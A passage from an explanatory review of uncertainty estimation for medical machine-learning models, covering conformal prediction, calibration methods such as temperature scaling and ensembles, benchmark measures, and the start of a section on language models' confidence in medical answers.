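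Garg and colleagues proposed a way to estimate accuracy at B from the model's confidence. If the model is right for 90% of test patients at A, they find the level that its confidence exceeds for 90% of all test patients there. If its confidence exceeds that level for only 80% of patients at B, the estimated accuracy at B is 80%. On benchmarks of images and text, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method must still fail for some shifts, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it fails when a model is wrong about a new kind of patient but has high confidence.

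Deep networks are often overconfident, and unequal class sizes often make this worse. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust the confidence separately for each class before estimating performance. This can correct errors visible in labelled data from A, but using the correction at B again assumes that it still holds there.

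In another approach, a learning algorithm compares the inputs from the two populations and either rejects the task or returns a model with a proof that its error is nearly optimal. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this framework to neural networks. The comparison protects against unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot detect a change confined to the labels, because two populations with identical inputs and opposite diagnoses would pass the same checks.

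Diagnoses from B establish the model's error there only if they come from a fair sample of its patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studied a model trained at one American hospital and applied to intensive care patients at three others. Outcomes such as a raised level of troponin, a sign of heart damage, were known only for patients whose clinicians had ordered the blood test. Clinicians order it for patients they are worried about, so the tested patients differ from the rest. The paper shows that methods which correct only for the change of hospital, or only for the selective testing, can misrepresent performance when both occur. The true error on the real patients remained unknown because not all of them had been tested.

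A hospital can avoid these assumptions by choosing 1,000 of its own patients at random and determining each one's diagnosis. By Hoeffding's inequality, the model's error at that hospital is then within 0.04 of the rate measured in this sample, whatever the shift, as long as the hospital's patients and equipment stay the same.

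## Prediction sets with a stated error rate

A hospital that knows the diagnoses of a random sample of its patients can use them to estimate a model's average error. It can also use them to turn the model's single answer into a list of diagnoses that contains the right one at a rate the hospital chooses, such as 90%. Researchers call the list a prediction set and the method conformal prediction. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed the method in the 1990s. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a patient who may have disease A, B, C or D. An ordinary model returns only B, while a conformal predictor set to 95% might return B and D, and the doctor can then order a test to tell them apart.

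### How to build a prediction set

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, works with any finished model and takes four steps:

1. Set aside n patients with known diagnoses who played no part in training. They form the calibration set.
2. Give each of them a score for how poorly the true diagnosis fits the model's output. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
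3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Despite its name, the calibration set does not make the model's probabilities calibrated. It only fixes the threshold.

Suppose a model distinguishes three causes of breathlessness, the calibration set has 99 patients, and α is 0.1. The required rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th score is 0.70, the set includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

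| New patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Pulmonary embolism | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | pneumonia |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | pneumonia, heart failure |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | all three |

A better model gives true diagnoses higher probabilities, which lowers the threshold and shortens the lists. A list can even be empty. With a threshold of 0.45, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.55, and patients 2 and 3 would get no diagnosis. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a variant that always lists at least one diagnosis. It adds diagnoses to the list, from most to least likely, until their total probability reaches a threshold.

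The method also works for numerical predictions. If a model predicts how far a drug will lower blood pressure, the score can be the distance between the predicted and the actual fall. With a 90th score of 6 mmHg and a predicted fall of 12 mmHg, the interval runs from 6 to 18 mmHg. Every patient gets an interval of the same width unless the developer divides each distance by the model's estimate of its uncertainty.

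### Why the error rate holds

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the order of the patients carries no information. Patients drawn independently from one population satisfy it. The assumption fails if the 99 calibration patients all came before the hospital bought a new scanner and the next patient came after, because the order then carries information.

Add the new patient's score for the true diagnosis to the 99 calibration scores, and suppose that no two scores are equal. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The true diagnosis is in the prediction set exactly when the new score holds one of the ranks from 1 to 90, so the probability is 90/100. For any n and α,

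P(the set contains the true diagnosis) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With only eight patients and α = 0.1, the required rank is 9, no such score exists, and the set must list every diagnosis.

The promised coverage does not depend on the model's accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores achieve it, because the threshold then includes a large random selection of diagnoses. A poor model can therefore be recognized by its long lists of diagnoses.

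### An average over patients

The 90% is an average over everyone the hospital sees. If coverage is 95% in nine tenths of patients and 45% in the remaining tenth, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which still meets the stated rate. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

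The 95% describes how often the procedure succeeds over many patients. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that nobody can attach such a probability to one particular set. Bellotti and Zhao read the set of B and D as meaning that the patient has one of these two diseases with 95% probability, which is too strong.

A guarantee for each individual would be far more useful, but Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that no method can offer a useful one without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short version of the proof. The proof applies to patients described by continuous measurements, where the chance that two patients have exactly the same description is zero.

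For any description x and any diagnosis y, however implausible, there could be a second population that matches the real one, except that a tiny share ε of its members have description x and all of these have diagnosis y. A guarantee that holds for every individual in every population must hold here too, so the set for x must contain y at least 90% of the time. A sample of n people from this second population has a probability of at least 1 − nε of including nobody with description x. When ε is small, the method therefore almost always receives data that could equally have come from the real population, so it must produce nearly the same sets in both. As ε shrinks to zero, the set for x in the real population must also contain y at least 90% of the time.

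Since y could be any of three diagnoses, each must appear in the prediction set at least 90% of the time, so the set must contain at least 2.7 diagnoses on average. A hospital could do equally well without using any patient data, by listing all three diagnoses 90% of the time and none the other 10%. For numerical outcomes, the prediction interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

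Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. The crude method of giving everyone 99.5% intervals achieves this, because even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, an overall error rate of 0.5% would amount to at most 5% within it. They proved that no method can do essentially better on average interval length. These theorems concern guarantees that hold for every possible population, so they do not rule out methods that assume risk changes smoothly with a patient's measurements, or separate guarantees for a few groups that the hospital names in advance. How many patients each group then needs depends on a second average in the guarantee.

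### An average over calibration sets

The proof also treats the calibration patients as random. But a hospital usually chooses one calibration set and keeps its threshold for years, and an unlucky set can leave coverage too low for every later patient.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured this effect on images of colon tissue. They trained a model on 10,000 images to recognise nine types of tissue, divided other images into many small calibration sets, and measured the coverage that each set produced. The target was 90%, and average coverage exceeded it, as the theory predicts. But 19% of calibration sets with ten images gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images per set, this shortfall disappeared.

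The mathematics predicts these results closely. Replace each score with the share of all patients who score lower. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage that a hospital will get equals the share at its threshold. Coverage therefore behaves like the kth smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, where k is the rank from step 3. Such a number follows a Beta distribution:

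coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

With ten calibration images, k is 10 and the threshold is the highest score. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten random numbers are below 0.85, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%.

| Calibration set (n) | Rank used (k) | Mean coverage | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 | 20% |
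| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 4.1 | 11% |
| 99 | 90 | 90.0% | 3.0 | 6% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 | below 0.001% |

The shortfall at 200 images is rare but possible. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating on about 1,000 patients, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

If a hospital cannot find that many, it can use a stricter threshold. Suppose it has 99 patients and wants to be 95% sure that coverage is at least 90%. The Beta distribution shows that it must set the threshold at the 95th score instead of the 90th, which raises average coverage to 95% and makes the lists longer. With 1,000 patients, the same assurance requires an average coverage of only about 91.5%. With fewer than 29, even the highest score is not strict enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that this stronger guarantee also requires patients drawn independently from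 one population, and that exchangeability alone is not enough.

### Separate thresholds for groups and diagnoses

Prediction sets can reach their target coverage overall and still omit the most dangerous diagnoses too often. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained five neural networks to distinguish seven skin conditions and set thresholds with 500 images at a time. Overall coverage matched the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

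To fix this, a hospital can run the procedure separately in each group, with one threshold for women and another for men, or one for patients under 25 and another for those over 25. The proof then applies within each group. According to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026), earlier work on skin images maintained coverage across demographic groups in this way. A hospital can also group patients by diagnosis, even though it does not yet know the new patient's diagnosis. It compares the new patient's score for melanoma only with the scores of past melanoma patients, the score for a mole only with those of past mole patients, and so on.

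Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis requires more calibration images. If melanoma makes up 2% of 500 calibration images, its threshold is based on ten images, and the chance of covering fewer than 85% of melanomas is again about 20%. With fewer than nine melanomas, every patient's list must include melanoma. Separate thresholds for each combination of diagnosis, sex and skin colour require even more images. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with enough images for all these groups might do better to train a more accurate model with them.

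Groups can also conceal differences between hospitals. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict death in intensive care, using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals and a second collection from several units of one hospital. They chose a measurement that some hospitals record more often than others, and set separate thresholds for patients with and without it. They tested three models in each collection. In all six cases, separate thresholds reduced the gap between 90% and the coverage in the worse of the two groups, by a median of 1.9 percentage points.

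When You and colleagues examined the 82-hospital data one hospital at a time, the benefit shrank for all three models and became a disadvantage for one. This is partly because errors at different hospitals cancel out when the data are combined. If a group has 85% coverage at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the combined figure is 90%, exactly on target. Combined figures also give more weight to hospitals where a group is common. A hospital therefore has to measure coverage on its own patients to know its own figure.

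### Changes in patients or equipment

Exchangeability can fail at a new hospital. Mehrtens and colleagues also trained networks to find tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes from three clinics. Coverage matched the target on new images from those clinics but fell below it on images from two other clinics. It also fell below the target when they kept the original clinics and changed only how common tumours were in the test data. This second failure is easy to overlook because each image still looks like those used in training.

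*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a larger drop in coverage for models of chronic kidney disease. With a target of 90%, coverage was 97% on the original data and between 22% and 25% on data from another hospital. Two of the models gave almost every patient there a single answer, which was wrong about three times in four. The study recommends monitoring coverage as an immediate signal that a model is outside its valid domain, but coverage can only be computed once the true diagnoses are known, so the signal is delayed where outcomes take months.

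If the old and new populations differ only in their mix of patients, the hospital can correct the threshold by importance-weighting the calibration scores. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a calibration set that is half infants and half adults, for a hospital where 5% of patients are infants. Infants then get a weight of 0.1 and adults a weight of 1.9.

Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. If w is a patient's weight, the effective size of the set is approximately

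(Σw)² / Σw²

In this example, 1,000 weighted calibration patients are equivalent to about 550 unweighted ones. If infants instead make up 5% of the calibration set and 50% of the hospital's patients, the equivalent number is only about 190, because the threshold depends heavily on 50 infants. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift here, as it does for error rates, and unlabelled records cannot confirm that assumption.

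Using a calibration set from the new hospital avoids the assumption. When Mehrtens and colleagues reset the threshold using 1,000 images from the two other clinics, coverage returned to its target. Someone has to label those images, and label new ones for each additional clinic and after any important change in patients or equipment.

### Short lists and other kinds of error

Coverage alone does not make a list useful. A test for one disease has two possible answers, so a list is informative only if it contains just one of them. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways to reach 90% coverage. In the first, 80% of patients get one correct answer, 10% get both answers and 10% get one wrong answer. In the second, 90% get both answers and 10% get one wrong answer, so every informative list is wrong. When they grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most lists at high coverage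 contained both. Whether informative lists help clinicians make better decisions has to be tested separately in experiments.

Some researchers keep only the lists with a single diagnosis, hoping these are more accurate. They were more accurate in the skin experiment, but because of the network's own confidence. The conformal guarantee does not limit the error rate among single-diagnosis lists. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend setting a confidence cut-off with a direct guarantee on the accuracy of the answers above it. This also requires data. For the lymph node images, 10,000 calibration images allowed a higher guaranteed accuracy than 1,000.

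Other extensions replace coverage with an error that matters more for the task. Conformal risk control, for example, can limit the average share of a tumour that a model fails to outline. The developer lowers the cut-off for marking a point as tumour until the average share missed in the calibration set is small enough. For a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, that average must be at most 9.91%. The method requires an error that shrinks as the marked area grows. It limits only the average error, so a model that outlines nine out of ten tumours perfectly and misses the tenth entirely still meets the 10% limit.

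A stricter family of methods, which includes "learn then test" and risk-controlling prediction sets, limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a rule with too high an error rate. Kladny and colleagues state that their criticism does not generally apply to these methods. The methods require the observed error rate to be below the target, by a wider margin when there are fewer patients. Suppose a hospital wants 90% confidence that a fixed rule has an error rate of at most 10%. With the simplest test, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, the observed error rate among 1,000 patients must be at most 6.6%. With 100 patients, the rule would fail the test even if it made no errors. Sharper tests require fewer patients, but testing many possible rules on the same patients requires stronger evidence for each.

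Error control can also determine which outputs a clinician sees, and researchers have extended this idea to language models that may decline to answer. *SafeImpute* (He, Ai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to missing laboratory values such as HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The system estimates each missing value, then decides whether to release the estimate by comparing its apparent reliability with that of past estimates whose errors were unacceptably large. Under exchangeability, this limits the expected share of unacceptable errors among the released values to a level the user chooses. A particular batch can still exceed that level, and a strict limit may leave many values missing.

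## Benchmark tests of methods that estimate uncertainty

Conformal prediction sets are short only if a model's scores separate easy patients from hard ones. Researchers have proposed many ways to get better scores from neural networks, and they compare these methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled cases that anyone can use.

### The network's own probability

A classification network first computes a number called a logit for each possible diagnosis. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

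p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. A yes-or-no diagnosis needs only one logit z, which gives the probability σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The probability of the chosen diagnosis is the network's confidence. It requires no extra computation, so a more elaborate method is worth the extra computation only if it estimates uncertainty better.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested whether a neural network's confidence matched its accuracy. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the small network LeNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%. ResNet-110, a newer network with 110 layers, was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5% because it was overconfident. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Once a network classifies nearly all its training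 images correctly, it can still reduce this loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same images rose.

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing every logit by the same number T, called the temperature:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T = 2, the probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% become 63%, 23% and 14%. The most likely diagnosis stays the same, so accuracy does too. Platt scaling, an older method for yes-or-no diagnoses, replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b). Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. The term b lets Platt scaling correct a model that overestimates every risk, which temperature scaling cannot do because it leaves a 50% risk at 50%.

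Developers choose T on labelled cases that played no part in training. Suppose a network has given yes-or-no diagnoses to 200 such patients, and z is the logit for the diagnosis it chose:

| Logit z | Patients | Confidence, σ(z) | Correct diagnoses | Confidence with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 88% | 73 | 73% |
| 4 | 100 | 98% | 88 | 88% |

Let cᵢ be 1 if the diagnosis of patient i was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The loss is lowest when

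Σ zᵢ ( σ(zᵢ/T) − cᵢ ) = 0

The sum is about 71 at T = 1 and close to zero at T = 2. Dividing the logits by 2 reduces the ECE from about 13 percentage points to almost zero. A new patient with a logit of 1 now gets a confidence of 62% instead of 73%.

Guo and colleagues reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting a single number, the temperature T, to 5,000 images. A more flexible method, which fits about 10,000 numbers to the same images, overfit and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Guo and colleagues used no medical data, and the 5,000 images came from the same source as the test images.

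### Dropout, ensembles and Bayesian approximations

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, temperature scaling does not change how patients rank by confidence, so it separates wrong diagnoses from correct ones no better than the original confidence does. Other methods make several predictions for each patient and measure how much those predictions vary.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, and developers normally stop using it when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they keep it on and run the same image through the network many times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their standard deviation measures its uncertainty.

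A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting values. All members usually learn from the same data, unlike the bootstrap models of Kompa and colleagues. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train as a single network.

A full Bayesian calculation would average over every possible setting θ of the network's parameters, weighted by how plausible the training data D make it:

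p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θ_m)

Nobody can compute these weights exactly for a large network, so researchers draw M settings of the parameters from an approximation. The Laplace approximation is a normal distribution centred on the trained parameters and narrow in directions where a small change makes the fit much worse. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the values the parameters take during training. Variational inference learns a distribution for the parameters instead of single values. Monte Carlo dropout also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which each random pattern of missing units is one draw.

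The average prediction hides whether the members agree. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, can separate disagreement between members from the doubt they share. For probabilities p_k it is H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which is zero for a certain diagnosis and 1 bit for a 50% risk. If p_m is the prediction of member m and p̄ is the average of all M members, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

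The first term on the right is the members' average entropy, which measures their doubt. The second is their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the joint prediction, which is zero only if they all agree. The equation follows from writing each divergence as Σ p_mk log₂(p_mk / p̄_k) and splitting the logarithm. One part cancels the members' entropies, and the other averages to H(p̄).

| Patient | Risk according to four members | Total entropy | Shared doubt | Disagreement |
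|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C | 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

Patients A and B have the same average risk and the same total entropy, but the ensemble's members disagree only about B. Researchers often call this disagreement epistemic uncertainty and the uncertainty the members share aleatoric. Patient C shows how these labels can mislead. Members trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, so if C belongs to a group missing from those data, all four members may be wrong without disagreeing.

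For numerical predictions, variance splits in the same way. If two members predict systolic blood pressures of 120 and 130 mmHg, each with a standard deviation of 8, the average variance is 64 and the variance between the predictions is 25. The total is 89, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 9.4 mmHg.

### How benchmarks score an uncertainty

Calibration error is the most common test, but it does not measure whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) showed this with two simulated models that gave the same 10,000 answers. The first model's confidence equalled its true chance of being right, which was spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The second model's confidence was the same set of values compressed into the range from 90% to 100%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02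 for the first and 0.45 for the second, but confidence was equally good at identifying mistakes in both. In each model, a random correct answer had an 82% chance of having higher confidence than a random wrong one (an AUROC of 0.82).

Another test supposes that the model answers only its most confident cases and defers the rest to a clinician. Ten invented patients, sorted by confidence, give the following results:

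| Confidence | Diagnosis | Answered share | Errors among answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.85 | right | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.80 | right | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
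| 0.65 | right | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Plotting the error rate against the answered share, rounded to the nearest 5%, gives this curve:

```
Error rate
30% |                                       *
25% |               *               *
20% |                   *               *
15% |                       *   *
10% |
 5% |
 0% |   *   *   *
    +------------------------------------------
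       10  20  30  40  50  60  70  80  90 100
                  Answered share (%)
```

Deferring the three least confident cases cuts the error rate from 30% to 14%. Deferring three more raises it, because the mistake made with 0.92 confidence is still included and there are fewer answers. The average height of the curve is 15%, compared with 30% for random deferral and 6.5% for a perfect ranking, which would put all three errors at the bottom. The AUROC for detecting errors is 16/21, or 0.76.

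Bernhardt and colleagues warn against comparing methods by this curve alone. An ensemble is often more accurate than a single network, so its curve starts lower even if its confidence scores are no better for finding mistakes.

Another test uses inputs from a different source than the training data, such as photographs of everyday objects shown to a network trained on retinal images. None of the network's possible answers is correct for these inputs, so researchers check whether its uncertainty is higher than for ordinary cases.

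### Detecting mistakes on medical images

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) applied Monte Carlo dropout to the detection of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They trained networks on 35,126 images and tested them on 53,576 others. For one test image, the predicted probability of disease averaged 36%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, and the network correctly called the image healthy. For another, the probability averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of 27 points, and the network wrongly called the image diseased.

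When the network deferred the images with the highest standard deviations, its performance on the rest improved. For moderate or worse disease, the AUROC rose from 0.927 on all images to 0.938 when 10% were deferred and 0.956 when 30% were deferred. For mild or worse disease, accuracy was at least 90% when 20% of images were deferred, compared with about 87% when the same number were deferred at random. Gains were similar on a separate collection of 1,200 images.

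The uncertainty also reflected clinical ambiguity in patients with one healthy eye and one diseased eye. With a cut-off of 20 percentage points, nearly 20% of the deferred images came from such patients, compared with about 8% of the images that were not deferred. The network classified each image without data from the other eye.

In this experiment, the network's ordinary output probability was a poor basis for choosing which images to defer. For mild disease, using it to defer up to about 30% of images was worse than deferring images at random. Leibig and colleagues concluded that Bayesian methods were necessary.

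Bernhardt and colleagues tested that conclusion more broadly. They compared nine confidence scores, including the plain output probability, on six collections of medical images: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinas. The alternatives included dropout, ensembles, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and a second network trained to predict the first one's confidence in the true class. To keep the comparison fair, they used the same network design and the same dropout during training for every score. They repeated the training five times and built ensembles of three networks.

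No method was consistently better than the plain output probability at detecting mistakes. Ensembles made more accurate diagnoses, for instance 68.2% instead of 66.3% on kidney cells, but they were not consistently better at detecting the mistakes that remained. Tests of the methods that need less computation gave the same result on two other network designs. The scores did help detect mistakes, with an AUROC above 0.75 on every collection. But on most collections many mistakes went undetected, even at a cut-off that deferred 20% of correct answers.

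The two studies reached different conclusions about the plain probability, even though both used retinal images from the same public competition. They used different network designs and measures of success. Leibig and colleagues measured how well the network detected disease in the remaining images, while Bernhardt and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The plain probability's worst result was also for mild disease, which the later study did not test separately. Neither study establishes which of these differences matters. The later study is stronger evidence against assuming that an elaborate method will help, because it covers more kinds of images and controls for accuracy, but it does not rule out a benefit for a particular task.

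### Changed and unfamiliar inputs

A method that adds little on ordinary cases may still help when the data change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained networks on photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, including blur, at five strengths each. They compared the networks' unadjusted probabilities with temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks.

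Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply with distortion because the temperature chosen for the original images no longer fitted. It was still better than no correction, but tended to do worse than dropout and ensembles. Ensembles were the most accurate and best calibrated under strong distortion, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Larger single networks did not perform as well as ensembles, so the advantage did not come only from having more parameters.

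This result is compatible with the finding that ensembles don't consistently detect mistakes in medical images. Ovadia and colleagues measured calibration on distorted photographs, while Bernhardt and colleagues measured how well confidence scores separated wrong answers from right ones, mostly on images similar to the training data. An ensemble can appropriately lower its confidence on a blurred image and still be no better at distinguishing right from wrong answers on clear images.

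These methods have more difficulty with completely unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues tested models trained on handwritten digits, and most of the methods gave high confidence for images that were not digits. Leibig and colleagues tested their retinal networks on about 49,000 photographs of everyday objects. Uncertainty was higher on average for the photographs than for real retinas, but the values overlapped because many retinas were also hard to classify. A separate model that represented what the training images looked like, and made no diagnosis, distinguished the photographs more clearly. *Trust Issues* (2020) also concludes that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs in medical records in table form.

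### Foundation models and pulse signals

Many developers of medical imaging systems now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images, and adapt it to particular tasks. In *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, Huang and Razavian (2026) tested such models on nine collections of retinal images, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only a final layer for the diagnosis. All the networks had the same basic design and size but different pretraining.

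On seven of the nine collections, a model pretrained on the same kind of medical image had the lowest ECE before recalibration. A model pretrained to label everyday photographs had the highest, also on seven of the nine. On one collection of chest X-rays that included COVID-19 cases, this photograph model had an ECE of 7.9%, compared with 1.5% for Rad-DINO, which was pretrained on chest X-rays. Networks of the same size differed fivefold in ECE, although Guo and colleagues had linked miscalibration to network size.

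A model could have a low ECE and still perform poorly on other measures. Of five models tested on a set of retinal images with four possible labels, one retinal model had the lowest ECE (4.4%) but also the worst Brier score and the lowest AUROC.

In 39 of the 45 combinations of model and collection, the ECE was lower after temperature scaling. This agrees with what Guo and colleagues found when calibration and test data came from the same source. But the sizes of the improvements are uncertain. Temperature scaling cannot change a model's accuracy, yet one model's reported accuracy on a retinal collection fell from 81% to 73%, so the figures before and after probably do not come from the same fitted model. Models with high calibration errors before scaling generally still had higher errors than the others afterward.

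Huang and Razavian did not test whether the models could detect their own mistakes or stay calibrated when the data shifted, so their results neither confirm nor refute the findings of Bernhardt and Ovadia on those points. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (Hu, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) used prediction sets to assess the uncertainty of cancer foundation models, but took the calibration and test patients from the same cohorts.

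The European metrology project QUMPHY compared eight methods on pulse signals from wearable devices. Its *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026) covers the detection of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, with two network designs. The project also tested isotonic regression, which adjusts probabilities with a flexible curve that never decreases.

| Method | ECE, AlexNet | ECE, ResNet |
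|---|---|---|
| Plain output probability | 12.2% | 9.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Ensemble with isotonic regression | 6.2% | 5.0% |

Dropout and ensembles both improved calibration, but neither was better for both networks. Isotonic regression lowered the ensembles' expected calibration error (ECE), but temperature scaling did not. After isotonic regression, however, the ResNet ensemble correctly classified only 46% of recordings with atrial fibrillation, down from 61%, and 95% of recordings without it, up from 88%. Unlike temperature scaling, isotonic regression can move a patient's probability across the 50% cut-off.

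QUMPHY also reports calibration separately for recordings with and without atrial fibrillation, and most methods look much worse by this measure. Some of that difference would appear even with a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model gives 100 people a 70% risk, 30 of them do not have the condition, and in a group made up of only those 30, the 70% estimate is far too high. A fairer check groups people by something known before the diagnosis, such as age.

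The test set contains 15,377 recordings from only 24 people, five of them without atrial fibrillation. Differences of a percentage point or two between methods could easily come from which people were included. In a separate test on systolic blood pressure, an ensemble's 68% intervals contained the true value about 70% of the time. The people in that test had also contributed recordings to the training data, so the result does not apply to new patients. The average error was 10 mmHg, compared with 15 mmHg for always predicting the median.

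### Patients missing from a benchmark

Researchers have plenty of data for further comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) lists 94 open clinical datasets used to develop and evaluate such methods, although it describes clinical use of the methods as uncommon. Even with more datasets, an experimenter has to choose which shifts to test. A method may work on blurred images and photographs of everyday objects but fail on a kind of patient the experimenter did not think to include.

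Suppose one in 500 patients has a form of pneumonia that every member of an ensemble classifies as healthy, giving the ensemble 98% confidence in the wrong answer, and the benchmark contains no such patients. The ensemble's calibration error, AUROC for detecting mistakes, and curve of error rate against the share of cases answered would be the same on this benchmark as if it diagnosed this pneumonia perfectly. A hospital that X-rays 20,000 patients a year would see 40 of these cases, and the ensemble would defer none of them.

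Including such patients in their true proportion would barely change the results. A benchmark of 5,000 X-rays would contain about ten, and misdiagnosing all ten would add only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. Researchers would probably notice the pattern only if they examined the confident mistakes one by one.

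## Tests of whether language models know when a medical answer is wrong

The networks in those benchmarks choose from a fixed list of diagnoses and give each one a probability. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write text instead. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one token and adds it to the text. None of these numbers is the probability that the finished advice is correct.

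### Errors in free text

The probability of a piece of text is how likely the model is to produce those exact words. It is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, each computed from the text before it. Suppose a model answers a question with "pulmonary embolism" 40% of the time, "PE" 20% of the time and "a blood clot in the lung" 10% of the time. No wording has a probability above 40%, but the model gives this diagnosis 70% of the time. Long answers also have low probabilities because they contain many tokens.

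A free-text answer can be partly right. If a paragraph of advice makes ten claims, and each independently has a 97% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only 74%. A single confidence figure for the paragraph would not show the reader which claim to check. Measuring the error is also harder for free text, because someone has to judge whether an answer means the same as the reference answer. Researchers often use a second language model as the judge, and it makes mistakes too. Most experiments avoid these problems by using multiple-choice exam questions, where the answer is a single letter.

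### Four signals from one question

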